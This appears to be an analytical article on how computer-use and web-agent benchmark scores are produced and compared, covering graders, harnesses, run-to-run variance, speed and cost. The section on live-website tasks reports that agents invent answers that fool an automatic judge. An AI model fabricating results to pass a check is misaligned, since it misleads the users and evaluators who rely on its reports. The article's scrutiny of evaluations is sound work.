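Few users have a reason to care about the number of steps itself. Someone with a fixed budget would let n2 use all 500, because it would still cost far less than GPT-5.5's $25.50 per task. But anyone waiting for the result needs to know how many minutes n2 takes, which Yutori doesn't report. Its low cost doesn't imply that it's fast, because at $4 per million output tokens, $1.46 could pay for as many as 365,000 tokens, about ten times what GPT-5.5 produced per task. For comparison, Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's runs with simulated delays took roughly 75 minutes per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40 for GPT-6 Astra.

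Speed affects the score on six of the 108 tasks, in which the screen keeps changing. In one, the agent has to book a hotel room while a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The pop-up's close button moves between the screenshot and the click, so a faster model has a better chance of hitting it. Six tasks are too few for this to raise a faster model's overall score by much.

### Where the rivals' scores came from

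Yutori compiled its launch table from several sources and left many cells blank. According to its footnotes, some figures come from companies that made neither n2 nor the model being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30.6% on OSWorld 2.0 comes from Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified comes from Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3. Some scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on other suites come from *Qwen-CUA*, which is about a direct competitor of n2. Alibaba and Moonshot had more reason to get the best out of their own models than out of Google's or OpenAI's.

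Fable 5's 66.1% score has no footnote. Steel.dev traces it to a comparison table that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. So n2 and Fable 5 nearly tie on scores that each model's maker measured separately.

Some of the launch table's figures also differ from XLANG Lab's. GPT-5.5 scores 47.5% there and 49.5% in XLANG Lab's tests, while Opus 4.8 scores 55.7% and 54.8%. The lower GPT-5.5 score favors n2, but the table has the higher score for Opus 4.8, so there is no sign that Yutori picked the lower figure each time. Yutori's later leaderboard uses XLANG Lab's scores for both models.

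Testers of OSWorld 2.0 don't all run the same benchmark, and several of their choices could shift a score by more than the 0.9 points at issue:

- **Tasks.** XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading between the June and August releases. Some testers use only the 82 tasks of the August release that work offline, as *RSIAgent* (2026) does. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch and later 65.7% on the offline subset.
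- **Grader.** A language model judges the parts of the work that a program can't check, which make up 11.5% of the total score. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this and Anthropic used Opus 4.8. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one Qwen model as the agent, the grader and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions. If one grader awarded an extra tenth of the judged credit, the score would rise by about 1.2 points.
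- **Failed set-ups.** *RSIAgent* counts a task whose set-up failed as zero. On 82 tasks, that can lower a partial score by up to 1.2 points compared with a successful attempt.
- **Choice of run.** Anthropic's score for Opus 5 is an average of five runs. Google's score for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three.

Opus 5's scores vary because of both such choices and chance. Anthropic measured 70.6%, Snorkel AI measured 68.3%, and OpenAI cites a run on the offline subset that gave 70.2%. Yutori doesn't state which release or grader it used for n2, so readers can't tell which of these differences apply to its score.

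### An outdated score for Claude Opus 4.7

The launch table also lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 85.3% for n2 and 78.0% for Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 score probably predates a correction to Anthropic's harness.

According to Steel.dev, Anthropic fixed its models' screen-zoom tool and allowed 128,000 tokens per turn. The company first used the revised harness for the Opus 4.8 score it published in May 2026, then re-tested some older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 now scores 78.5%, compared with 72.5% in Yutori's table, and Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%. gentic.news' *Agents that can actually drive your computer* lists Opus 4.7 at 82.8%, 4.8 points above Yutori's figure. The article doesn't describe the harness, but the increase is similar in size to the other two.

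The table therefore seems to mix scores from before and after the correction, since its figures for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 come from the revised harness. With 361 tasks and one run of each model, the 95% interval for the difference between two models extends about 5.5 points either way. A 7.3-point lead over Opus 4.7's old score is therefore unlikely to be chance, but a 2.5-point lead over its new score easily could be.

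### How the standings changed

n2 was not at the top even on the day it launched, since Yutori's own table listed Opus 5 at 70.6%. Eight days later, the company's leaderboard placed n2 sixth. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72.6%, and Muse Spark 1.3 had also moved just ahead of n2.

Steel.dev lists eight systems above 66%, three of which are missing from Yutori's leaderboard: Simular Sai at 73.0%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 70.5% and Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%. How far n2 trails is uncertain because Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI and Google used the offline subset. But the 12.7-point gap to Fable 5.1 is much larger than the differences between testers described above. A buyer who read in August that n2 was close to the frontier would have needed to check again in September.

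### How XLANG Lab verifies a score

XLANG Lab offers to run other people's agents on OSWorld, the older suite, which avoids most of these differences. The lab made this offer because, when it revised OSWorld in 2025, it found that people who discovered faulty tasks seldom reported them. Many repaired their own copies, and some altered tasks to get higher scores, so results from different groups were no longer comparable.

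The project site of *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for an official re-run. A developer arranges a session with the OSWorld team, uploads the agent's code and agrees to its publication, but the model can stay behind a private interface. The team runs the agent on its own cloud machines, up to 50 at once, and reports the score. It also publishes trajectories, step-by-step records of what the agent saw and did, so outsiders can check whether a pass was deserved.

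A second route is for a "trusted institution" to send in its own trajectories and monitoring data instead of having the team run the agent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the team's results from 7 August, doesn't show which route each entry took, so some official scores may be makers' own runs that the team has checked.

The copy does record the step limit and whether the agent received extra help. Holo3 and Claude Opus 5 both had 100 steps. Neither could act by writing code, received the accessibility tree (a text description of what is on the screen), or made several attempts and kept the best. For these two models, this answers most of the questions that remain open for n2 on OSWorld 2.0.

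The number of tasks is still unclear, because testers may leave out the eight that need Google Drive. According to OSWorld's documentation, the scoring program divides by the number of tasks attempted, and testers are asked to state which set they used. A score of 80.4% on 361 tasks would become 78.7% on 369 if the agent failed all eight, and 80.8% if it passed them all.

### Three points between Holo3 and Claude Opus 5

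Holo3-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it takes little compute to run. H Company built it from one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and released the weights. Its official score is 80.4%, compared with 83.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.

The leaderboard gives a standard deviation for each entry. For most entries it is 0.0 because the model ran only once, and a single run can't show how much scores vary between runs. Among the ten highest scores for models without extra tools, only Holo3's is based on more than one run. Its two runs have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which would fit scores of about 78.8% and 82.0%.

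Two runs are too few to estimate run-to-run variation well. The standard 95% interval for two runs uses a multiplier of 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, so Holo3's average would be uncertain by 12.7 × 2.2 / √2, or about 20 points either way. The binomial standard error gives a tighter limit, because run-to-run variation can't exceed it when tasks vary independently. For a model that scores 80.4% on 361 tasks, it is 2.1 points. The true standard deviation is therefore probably a little below the 2.2 points calculated from the two runs.

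Entries with more runs give a better estimate. Simular's Agent S3 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs with GPT-5, and 1.1 over five runs with Claude Opus 4.5. Taking 1.5 for both Holo3 and Opus 5, the standard error of the difference between Holo3's two-run average and Opus 5's single run is

√( 1.5² / 2 + 1.5² ) = 1.8 points

On these tasks, Holo3 could be from 6.6 points behind Opus 5 to 0.6 points ahead. For new tasks of the same kind, the range is roughly from 8 points behind to 2 ahead. These ranges are too wide to show either that Opus 5 is better or that Holo3 matches it within 5 points. Holo3 does appear to be worse than Fable 5, which leads it by 5.6 points on the same tasks, with an interval from 2.0 to 9.2 points.

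Anyone with the published trajectories could make a paired comparison, which would be more precise. If a single run of each model had different outcomes on 15% of the 361 tasks, the interval for the difference on new tasks would extend 4.0 points either way, compared with 5.6 points if the runs were treated as unrelated. More runs would also help, and anyone with suitable hardware can run Holo3 again because its weights are public.

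### The official score and H Company's own

H Company's launch post, *Holo3* (31 March 2026), reported 77.8% for this model, and the description published with the weights, *Holo3 35B A3B*, gives the same figure. The official score from three weeks later is 2.6 points higher. If H Company made only one run, the gap could easily be chance. Either way, the re-run gives no reason to suspect that the company exaggerated.

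Other makers' figures are also mostly close to the official ones. The maker's figure for Muse Spark 1.1 comes from Yutori's launch table, and the others from Steel.dev.

| Model | Official score | Maker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 61.4 |

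If a maker submitted its own entry, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both columns could describe the same run. Kimi K2.5's identical scores might be an example.

Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. Its official run dates from March, before Anthropic revised its harness, and Anthropic's 78.5% dates from after the revision. Holo3 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 8.3 points on the official board, but by only 1.9 if Anthropic's newer figure is right. Giving every model the same step limit doesn't guarantee that each has a harness that suits it. For the first verified results, XLANG Lab wrote the Claude agent itself, drawing largely on code from an earlier project.

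Mixing the two columns can also reverse the models' ranking. In H Company's own tests, its larger Holo3 model, with 122 billion parameters, scored 78.85%, a point above the smaller one. But the smaller model would rank higher in a table with its score from XLANG Lab and the larger model's score from H Company.

The official entry is good evidence that Holo3 solves about 80% of these tasks within 100 steps using only screenshots. H Company's cost comparison with frontier models is less complete because it plots scores against the price per million output tokens, about $1.80 for Holo3, rather than the cost per task.

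### Practice on similar tasks

Re-running the test can't show whether a model trained on its tasks, because a model that had memorized some of the solutions would score just as well on XLANG Lab's machines as on its maker's. OSWorld's tasks and checkers have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI rates the risk that they have entered training data as medium. Holo3 could also have been exposed to them earlier, when Alibaba trained the Qwen model it is built on.

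Practice on similar tasks is more likely than memorization and harder to classify. H Company used coding agents to build imitation business websites, with tasks and programs that check the results, and trained Holo3 on them. For n2, Yutori generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of applications, with checkers that inspect the final state of the machine, much as OSWorld's do. Yutori then used the new model's failures to decide which tasks to generate next.

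None of this is improper, and it probably makes both models more useful. But training can close a gap on familiar tasks while leaving much of it open on others, as it did for Cognition's SWE-Check. *Holo3.1* reports that customers using Holo3 ran into this problem, as strong results in one setting often did not carry over to phones or other harnesses. The 35-billion-parameter version scored 67% on AndroidWorld, a suite of phone tasks, before further training raised its score to 79.3%.

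Outside OSWorld, H Company reports that Holo3 beat larger models on a suite of 486 business tasks. The company wrote that suite itself, so it has the same weakness as the coding-tool makers' private benchmarks. A better check would be a test that is new to the model and written by someone else. OSWorld 2.0 is a natural candidate because it appeared three months after Holo3, but neither Yutori's nor Steel.dev's list for that benchmark includes a Holo3 score. H Company introduced a successor to Holo3 in September, in *Holo4* (Theillard, 2026).

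## Fara-7B, UI-TARS and Navigator n1.5: who decides that a web task succeeded

OSWorld's checkers can inspect the machine after an agent has finished, because the tester owns it. On a real shop or booking site, the records that would show whether the agent succeeded belong to another company, and the tester sees only the pages. Usually a person or another AI model has to judge from screenshots whether the agent did what the task asked.

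Makers of fast web agents mostly use two suites of such tasks. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites.

### Why tasks on live websites are hard to score

Tasks on live websites expire. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents, gives an example in *Training & evaluating browser agents*: a WebVoyager task to find a hotel in Chennai for a night in December 2023. Testers can change the date or drop the task, and they don't all choose the same way. Google kept 559 of the 643 tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025), while Microsoft kept 595. Leaving out tasks can shift a score, as on OSWorld, and these two lists differ by at least 36 tasks.

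Websites also block agents, so a score depends partly on the browser service. When Microsoft collected training examples of shopping for a single item, 9% of attempts ended in a verified success with ordinary browsers and 35% with Browserbase's.

Even when the page loads, a failure can look like a success. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web in *An Illusion of Progress?* and had people grade six agents' attempts. For the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, 57.7% of errors involved filters or sorting. A page of apartments may look right even though the agent never set the price limit. Agents also invent answers, and Xue and colleagues found that these often misled WebVoyager's automatic judge, which reads the agent's final answer.

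The researchers' own judge, WebJudge, ignores the agent's final answer. A language model lists the task's requirements and picks out the most relevant screenshots by rating each one. It then uses the requirements, those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts.

### Fara-7B and larger models

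In November 2025, Microsoft released Fara-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a browser from screenshots. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) describe training it on about 145,000 successful attempts by a system of larger models, which cost roughly $1 each. They compared it with other agents over three runs, using automatic judges. The scores below are percentages.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Cost per WebVoyager task |
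|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6 | 57.7 | $0.316 |
| o3 | 79.3 | 55.4 | $0.514 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 34.1 | $0.025 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9 | 42.9 | $0.913 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4 | 31.3 | $0.082 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 34.6 | $0.302 |

GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o are general models. They ran in a Microsoft harness that marks the clickable parts of a page. Computer-use-preview is a specialized model that OpenAI offers to developers, and UI-TARS is a small open model from ByteDance.

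Awadallah and colleagues call Fara-7B "competitive with much larger frontier models". That holds for GPT-4o, but GPT-5 scores 17 points higher than Fara-7B on WebVoyager and 24 points higher on Online-Mind2Web. The results table in Microsoft's launch announcement, *Fara-7B*, leaves out GPT-5 and o3.

Fara-7B's WebVoyager result against computer-use-preview is statistically stronger than most claims of a match. With three runs of 595 tasks, and two thirds of the single-run variance coming from variation between runs, the 95% interval puts Fara-7B between 1 point behind computer-use-preview and 6 points ahead. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, provided the judge treated both models alike. It would fail that test on Online-Mind2Web, where it is 9 points behind.

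That second result reverses on Microsoft's own suite, WebTailBench, where Fara-7B scored 38.4% and computer-use-preview scored 25.7%. Microsoft graded the suite with the same judge that had selected Fara-7B's training examples, so Fara-7B may have had an advantage from learning from attempts the judge approved. After Microsoft revised the judge and refreshed 270 tasks, Fara-7B scored 24.1% for fully successful outcomes.

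### Browserbase's human check

Browserbase tested Fara-7B and similar open models on the 595 WebVoyager tasks and had people review the screenshots, steps and final state of the page. Fara-7B scored 62%, 11.5 points below the automatic judge's figure. One run of 595 tasks has a standard error of 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

According to Awadallah and colleagues, every model in the test scored lower with human graders than with the automatic judge, which puts UI-TARS below the 66.4% it scored in Microsoft's runs. Browserbase writes that UI-TARS "performed far worse than its published numbers" and that many of its supposed successes were incomplete or wrong.

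Lenient judging may not explain the whole shortfall. The websites had changed since ByteDance's test, the task list differed, and the harness may have suited UI-TARS less well than ByteDance's own. The result is good evidence that the published score didn't carry over to this test, but it doesn't show which of these causes mattered most.

The test included only models with 7 billion parameters, so it also can't confirm that Fara-7B matches a larger one. Microsoft warns against comparing Fara-7B's 62% with Browserbase's standard scores, because those don't allow retries after browser errors. This makes it hard to use an older result for comparison, the 61.0% on WebVoyager that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists for OpenAI's model, which also came from human grading by Browserbase.

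Browserbase describes its method as "pass@1 with up to 5 retries". Microsoft says that in its own tests, the harness retries only when a browser error cuts an attempt short, never after a completed but wrong attempt. If such errors stopped a fifth of attempts, a model that would otherwise solve 62% of tasks would score about 50% without retries and 62% with them. Retrying after every failure would inflate scores much more, because a task would count as solved if any of six attempts succeeded (pass@6).

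Finally, Browserbase had an interest in the outcome because Microsoft had chosen it as its exclusive partner for training, testing and deploying Fara-7B. Microsoft also helped update the task list. The human graders gave Fara-7B a considerably lower score than Microsoft had, so there is no sign that they were generous to it. Still, Fara-7B was trained partly on sessions in Browserbase's browsers, and UI-TARS presumably wasn't.

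### The arithmetic of a faulty judge

Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share p of tasks. The judge accepts a share s of its successes and, by mistake, a share f of its failures. The score that the judge reports is

judged score = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If the judge accepts 95% of successes (s) and 20% of failures (f), a reference model with a true success rate of 60% scores 0.95 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 65%. A fast model with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.95 × 50 + 0.20 × 50 = 57.5%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 7.5 points because the judge's errors multiply every gap by s − f, which is 0.75 here.

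A margin shrinks in the same way. To allow a true shortfall of at most 5 points with this judge, a tester has to set the margin at 3.75 points in judged scores. Reaching the same certainty with the smaller margin takes about 1.8 times as much data (1 / 0.75²).

An unreliable judge can still produce an accurate overall score, because its mistakes can cancel out. For example, a judge that wrongly rejects 4% of all attempts and wrongly accepts another 4% reports 80% for a model whose true success rate is 80%. *StructAgent* (2026) gives a real case in which a judge modeled on WebJudge accepted 7 failures and rejected 14 successes across 150 attempts. The judge was wrong on 14% of the attempts, but the success rate it reported was only 4.7 points too low.

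The comparison becomes much less reliable if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose it accepts 95% of both models' successes, but also accepts 10% of the reference model's failures and 30% of the fast model's. This could happen if, perhaps, the fast model more often stops at a page that looks right. The reference model, with a true success rate of 60%, then scores 61%, while the fast model, with a true rate of 50%, scores 62.5% and appears better. Adding tasks or runs would only make this false result look more certain.

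Fara-7B's scores show how much this can matter. If its true rate on WebVoyager was 62%, the automatic judge must have accepted at least 30% of its failures to arrive at 73.5%. The following estimates for computer-use-preview assume that the judge accepted every true success. Its true rate was about 58% if the judge also accepted 30% of its failures, which would put Fara-7B 4 points ahead, but about 68% if the judge accepted only 10%, which would put Fara-7B 6 points behind.

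Xue and colleagues published enough totals to work out WebJudge's errors for individual agents. These are the figures with o4-mini as the judging model:

| Agent | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Human score | WebJudge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 155 of 184 (84%) | 20 of 116 (17%) | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 129 of 169 (76%) | 13 of 131 (10%) | 56.3 | 47.3 |

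WebJudge was stricter with Claude, which widened a 5-point gap in the human scores to 11 points. Part of the difference in strictness may be due to chance, since each row covers only 300 attempts.

Judges can be more accurate if they see more than screenshots. *WebRetriever* (2026) presents a judge that also reads the requests a page sends while the agent uses it, which helps it tell whether the agent applied a filter. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web attempts by three older agents, compared with about 87% for WebJudge. Its few errors will still bias a comparison if they favor one model, so a tester should have people grade a random sample of each model's attempts without knowing which model made them.

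### Navigator n1.5: a higher score after outside checking

Human checking can also raise a score. Yutori's Navigator n1.5, a predecessor of Navigator n2, clicks and types in a browser and can also run short programs that read a page or fill in a form. *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reported 94.5% on Online-Mind2Web at launch in May. Yutori raised the figure to 97.3% in July, after the benchmark's authors at Ohio State University and the company Careerflow evaluated the agent.

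Yutori dates the verified result to June, so the agent may have attempted the tasks again. In that case, chance could explain the 2.8-point difference. If the outside reviewers graded the original attempts, they must have been more lenient than Yutori on about eight tasks. Neither explanation suggests that Yutori exaggerated.

Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* describes a procedure in which several trained reviewers judge each attempt and a further check settles disagreements. The agent's maker pays $3,500 for a full set of 300 attempts, and part of that fee goes to the Ohio State group. The fee is the same whatever the result, but reviewers who depend on makers for business still have some reason to please them. Outsiders can check some of the work because the OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* provides human verdicts for individual tasks.

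Cost also explains why makers prefer automatic judges. At its WebVoyager cost of 2.5 cents per task, Fara-7B could attempt 300 tasks for $7.50. Having people grade those attempts would cost more than 400 times as much.

Navigator n1.5's lead over larger models is harder to interpret than its own score. Yutori lists GPT-5.4 at 92.8%, which OpenAI measured without disclosing its method. Claude Opus 4.8's 84.1% comes from Browserbase, which used its own automatic judge. Yutori notes these differences, but a stricter judge could explain much of Opus 4.8's 13-point deficit.

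Yutori tried to avoid the problem with its own suite, Navi-Bench, which checks results without relying on a language model to judge success. For a restaurant booking, a small program reads the selected date and time from the page's code and compares them with the request. On the second version of the suite, Navigator n1.5 scored 88.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.0%. But Yutori trained the earlier Navigator n1 with rewards from the same kind of check, according to its *Introducing Navigator* (2025). If it did so again for n1.5, that agent had more relevant training than GPT-5.4.

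Online-Mind2Web now has little room left to separate the best agents. Navigator n1.5 failed eight of the 300 tasks, and Careerflow lists another agent, Hark's Handoff, at 97.67%, which is one fewer failure.

### Several scores for the same reference model

The table lists some of the Online-Mind2Web scores for two widely used reference systems and for the model that OpenAI offers to developers:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Who judged |
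|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | benchmark's authors | people |
| OpenAI Operator | 58.3 | benchmark's authors | WebJudge with o4-mini |
| OpenAI Operator | 71.8 | benchmark's authors | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 44.3 | Browserbase | people |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 42.9 | Microsoft | WebJudge with o4-mini |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0 | Google | people |
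| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 65.7 | Browserbase | people |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 57.3 | leaderboard entry | WebJudge |

All three Operator scores come from Xue and colleagues, who judged the same attempts in three ways. Google DeepMind had three people judge each task and used the majority verdict for Gemini's 69.0%, and the benchmark's organizers validated the results. The 57.3% score comes from the official leaderboard, which ranks automatic and human scores separately. Yutori gives both figures for each system.

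The choice of judge changes which system ranks higher. Human raters put Gemini almost 8 points ahead of Operator, while WebJudge put Operator 1 point ahead. Google's raters considered whether the final answer was correct, but the leaderboard's rules keep that answer from WebJudge. The rules also recommend describing each action in detail, so an agent that reports only the coordinates of its clicks may give WebJudge too little information to judge the task.

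The error rates calculated above could account for most of the gap between the two Gemini scores. If Gemini's true success rate were 69.0%, it would score 63% under WebJudge's error rates for Operator and 56% under its error rates for Claude. Under the same error rates, an agent that never failed would score only 76 to 84%.

The gap between Operator and computer-use-preview has a different cause. Operator was a finished product, but developers have to supply their own harness for computer-use-preview. Other models' scores vary with the harness too. GPT-5 scored 57.7% in Microsoft's harness, but *Online Mind2Web*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, lists it at 42.3% in one harness and 32.0% in another.

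### Fara1.5 and its reference scores

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report 72.3% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's successor to Fara-7B, compared with 64.7% for Navigator n1, 58.3% for Operator and 57.3% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They took the rivals' scores from the leaderboard's automatic ranking and scored their own model with WebJudge, so the judging method is at least the same. Using Navigator n1's human-judged score of 78.7% would turn Fara1.5's 8-point lead into a 6-point deficit, but it would compare a human-judged score with an automatic one.

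Other conditions still differed. Microsoft updated expired tasks and reran tasks without Browserbase if a site had blocked the first attempt. When the model stopped to ask the user a question, the harness sent a standard reply telling it to continue. The rivals' attempts were also made in 2025, on older versions of the websites.

The same report includes a newer reference model, GPT-5.4, which Microsoft used to generate Fara1.5's training examples. GPT-5.4 scored 83.4% in Microsoft's harness, 11 points above Fara1.5. If WebJudge's error rates for Operator also apply to these two models, the true gap would be about 17 points. Fara1.5 therefore compares well with the proprietary agents of 2025 but not with GPT-5.4.

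A Microsoft product page lists the same version of Fara1.5 at "90+%" on Online-Mind2Web and doesn't explain the difference from 72.3%. Human grading could explain it, because the model's true success rate would be between about 82% and 94% if WebJudge's error rates for Operator and Claude also applied to Fara1.5. Comparing the 90% with Operator's 58.3% would give Fara1.5 a lead of more than 30 points, but the report's own comparison, which uses WebJudge for both models, shows a lead of 14.

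## Browser Use's fast models: how speed and cost are measured

Showing that a fast web agent matches a slower one requires measuring speed as well as judging success, and speed has no standard definition. Browser Use makes an open-source library for web agents and sells models to run in it. In October 2025 it launched BU 1.0, which it said was as accurate as frontier computer-use models and several times faster.

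BU 1.0 was plausibly as accurate as four rival models, but the evidence was thin. Zunic's *Speed Matters* reports that BU 1.0 scored 65.7% on Online-Mind2Web. Because the model works mostly from a page's text, Zunic adapted the benchmark's judge to read that text as well as the screenshots. The launch post puts the four rivals at about 65% too. Müller's later post, *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, lists scores for them between 55% and 69%, depending partly on the harness. Each model ran the 300 tasks only once, so chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points.

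### Three speed-ups for one model

The launch post, Zunic's *The Fastest Web Agent in the World*, gives speed-ups of six, four and two times. The figure of four fits the published times. BU 1.0 took about 68 seconds per task and its rivals took 225 to 330, so it was 3.3 to 4.9 times as fast. A factor of six would require a rival that took about 408 seconds, and none did. The factor of two appears in the set-up instructions and in an offer to speed up companies' existing workflows. Zunic doesn't define it, but it may refer to whole workflows, where the browser's own delays reduce the overall gain. A day later, *Speed Matters* repeated the sentence from the set-up instructions but changed the two to a six.

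The 68 seconds covers only model inference, the time the model takes to generate its actions. It excludes page loads, clicks and typing. If these added 60 seconds to every model's time, BU 1.0 would take 128 seconds and its rivals 285 to 390, and its speed advantage would shrink to between 2.2 and 3 times. *Speed Matters* nevertheless gives 68 seconds as the agent's average time to complete a task.

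Zunic also doesn't state where the rivals' times come from. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* includes latency measurements on the same benchmark in Browserbase's harness. If Browser Use took the rivals' times from there, the systems it compares differ in harness as well as model.

### From tokens per second to finished tasks

The time an agent needs for a task is

time per task = number of steps × (model time per step + browser time per step)

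Tokens per second, the speed at which a model writes, affects only part of the model time. Providers sell this speed as a service, such as OpenAI's mode in which GPT-5.6 Luna should nearly always exceed 100 tokens per second. On Browser Use's servers, ten output tokens took 62.6 milliseconds, and most of BU 1.0's actions need only 10 to 15 tokens. Writing an action therefore usually takes less than 0.1 seconds of the model's average 3-second step. Doubling the writing speed would save about 0.05 seconds, or more if the model writes out its reasoning first. Leaving out a screenshot saves about 0.8 seconds, so BU 1.0 requests one only when it needs to see the page.

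Seconds per step is a better measure, but it ignores the number of steps in a task. Browser Use's claim of 20 steps per minute is the same 3 seconds per step in another form, so it has the same limitation. In *What LLM model should I use for Browser Use?*, Yue writes that each step of the company's bu-ultra agent is slower than a call to an ordinary frontier model, but the agent needs far fewer steps and gets through about 14 tasks an hour, compared with about 6 for GPT-5.

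Total time per task covers every step, but a model can keep it low by giving up early. Dividing the average time per attempt by the success rate gives the time per successful task, which also counts time spent on failed attempts. Browser Use published the figures needed for this calculation when it launched BU 2.0 in January 2026, but it didn't name the benchmark.

| Model | Success rate | Seconds per task | Seconds per successful task |
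|---|---|---|---|
| BU 2.0 | 83.3% | 62 | 74 |
| BU 1.0 | 74.7% | 58 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 104 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 196 | 276 |

BU 1.0 takes less time per attempt than BU 2.0 but more per successful task. Browser Use says BU 2.0 matches Opus 4.5 and is "40% faster", which here means it takes 40% less time, or runs at about 1.7 times the speed.

Some testers average the time of only the successful attempts. That can make a weak model look fast, because it may succeed only on the short tasks.

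### Where an agent's time goes

The most detailed measurements of an agent's time are in *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, June 2025), which timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. At each step the agent took a screenshot, planned an action, found the coordinates to click, acted, and then checked whether the action had worked. It took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person can do in under 30 seconds.

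Planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Screenshots and actions together took only 2% to 5%. If planning and reflection became four times as fast and nothing else changed, the whole task would be 2.3 times as fast where they took 75% of the time and 3.4 times as fast where they took 94%.

Generating text faster would have helped much less, because processing long prompts took up most of the planning and reflection time. Each prompt contained the screenshots and plans from all the earlier steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If the time per step rose steadily to three times its starting value by step 50, a 50-step attempt would take 2.7 times as long as a 25-step one, rather than twice as long. BU 1.0 reduces this effect by placing the history before the current page in the prompt, so that the server can reuse its earlier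 work on the history.

Abhyankar and colleagues also worked out an efficient sequence of human actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Even the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, which is enough to cancel a large gain in generation speed. For example, if a reference model needs 20 steps, each with 10 seconds of inference and 2 seconds of browser time, it takes 240 seconds. A model that responds twice as fast but needs 35 steps takes 245 seconds.

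To combine success with efficiency, the researchers proposed a weighted efficiency score. An agent earns nothing for a failed task. For a solved one, it earns the number of steps in the human sequence divided by the number it took:

efficiency score = average over all tasks of [ solved (1 or 0) × human steps / agent's steps ]

UI-TARS-1.5 and Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had nearly equal success rates on OSWorld, 42.5% and 41.4%. Their efficiency scores were 23.7% and 28.2%, so UI-TARS wasted more steps. It might still have finished sooner, because it makes one model call per step and Agent S2 makes several.

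### A cheap model that was not the quickest

Browser Use now tests models on 180 long tasks on live websites. A language model scores each attempt out of 100 against a weighted list of requirements. *Best model for browser agents* (2026) gives results from 29 October for Browser Use's own BU fast and for 39 settings of other companies' models. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Median minutes |
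|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 81.3 | $1.92 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, high | 79.0 | $1.26 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 74.7 | $0.75 | 4.6 |
| BU fast | 72.9 | $0.11 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 72.0 | $5.19 | 17.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 64.3 | $0.077 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 36.2 | $0.013 | 1.4 |

BU fast cost about an eleventh as much as GPT-6.1 Terra but took slightly longer and scored 6 points less. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort took half as long as BU fast and scored slightly higher, but cost about seven times as much. BU fast's advantage over both models on this benchmark is its price. GPT-6 Luna at low effort was the fastest setting, but its score was less than half of BU fast's.

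The table's scores also depend on the harness, because BU fast ran in Browser Use's own agent and the other companies' models ran in BrowserCode, a separate open-source harness. According to the documentation for a November release, Zunic's *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026), BU fast is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at medium effort. If that was already true in October, the 8.6-point gap between BU fast and GPT-6 Luna at medium effort comes from the harness and chance. Terra might also have scored higher in Browser Use's agent, so its lead over BU fast could be larger than 6 points when both use the same harness.

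The costs include only the model's tokens. A cloud browser at $0.06 an hour adds about 1 cent to a 9-minute task, which is a small addition even at BU fast's price. Web searches and proxy connections cost extra.

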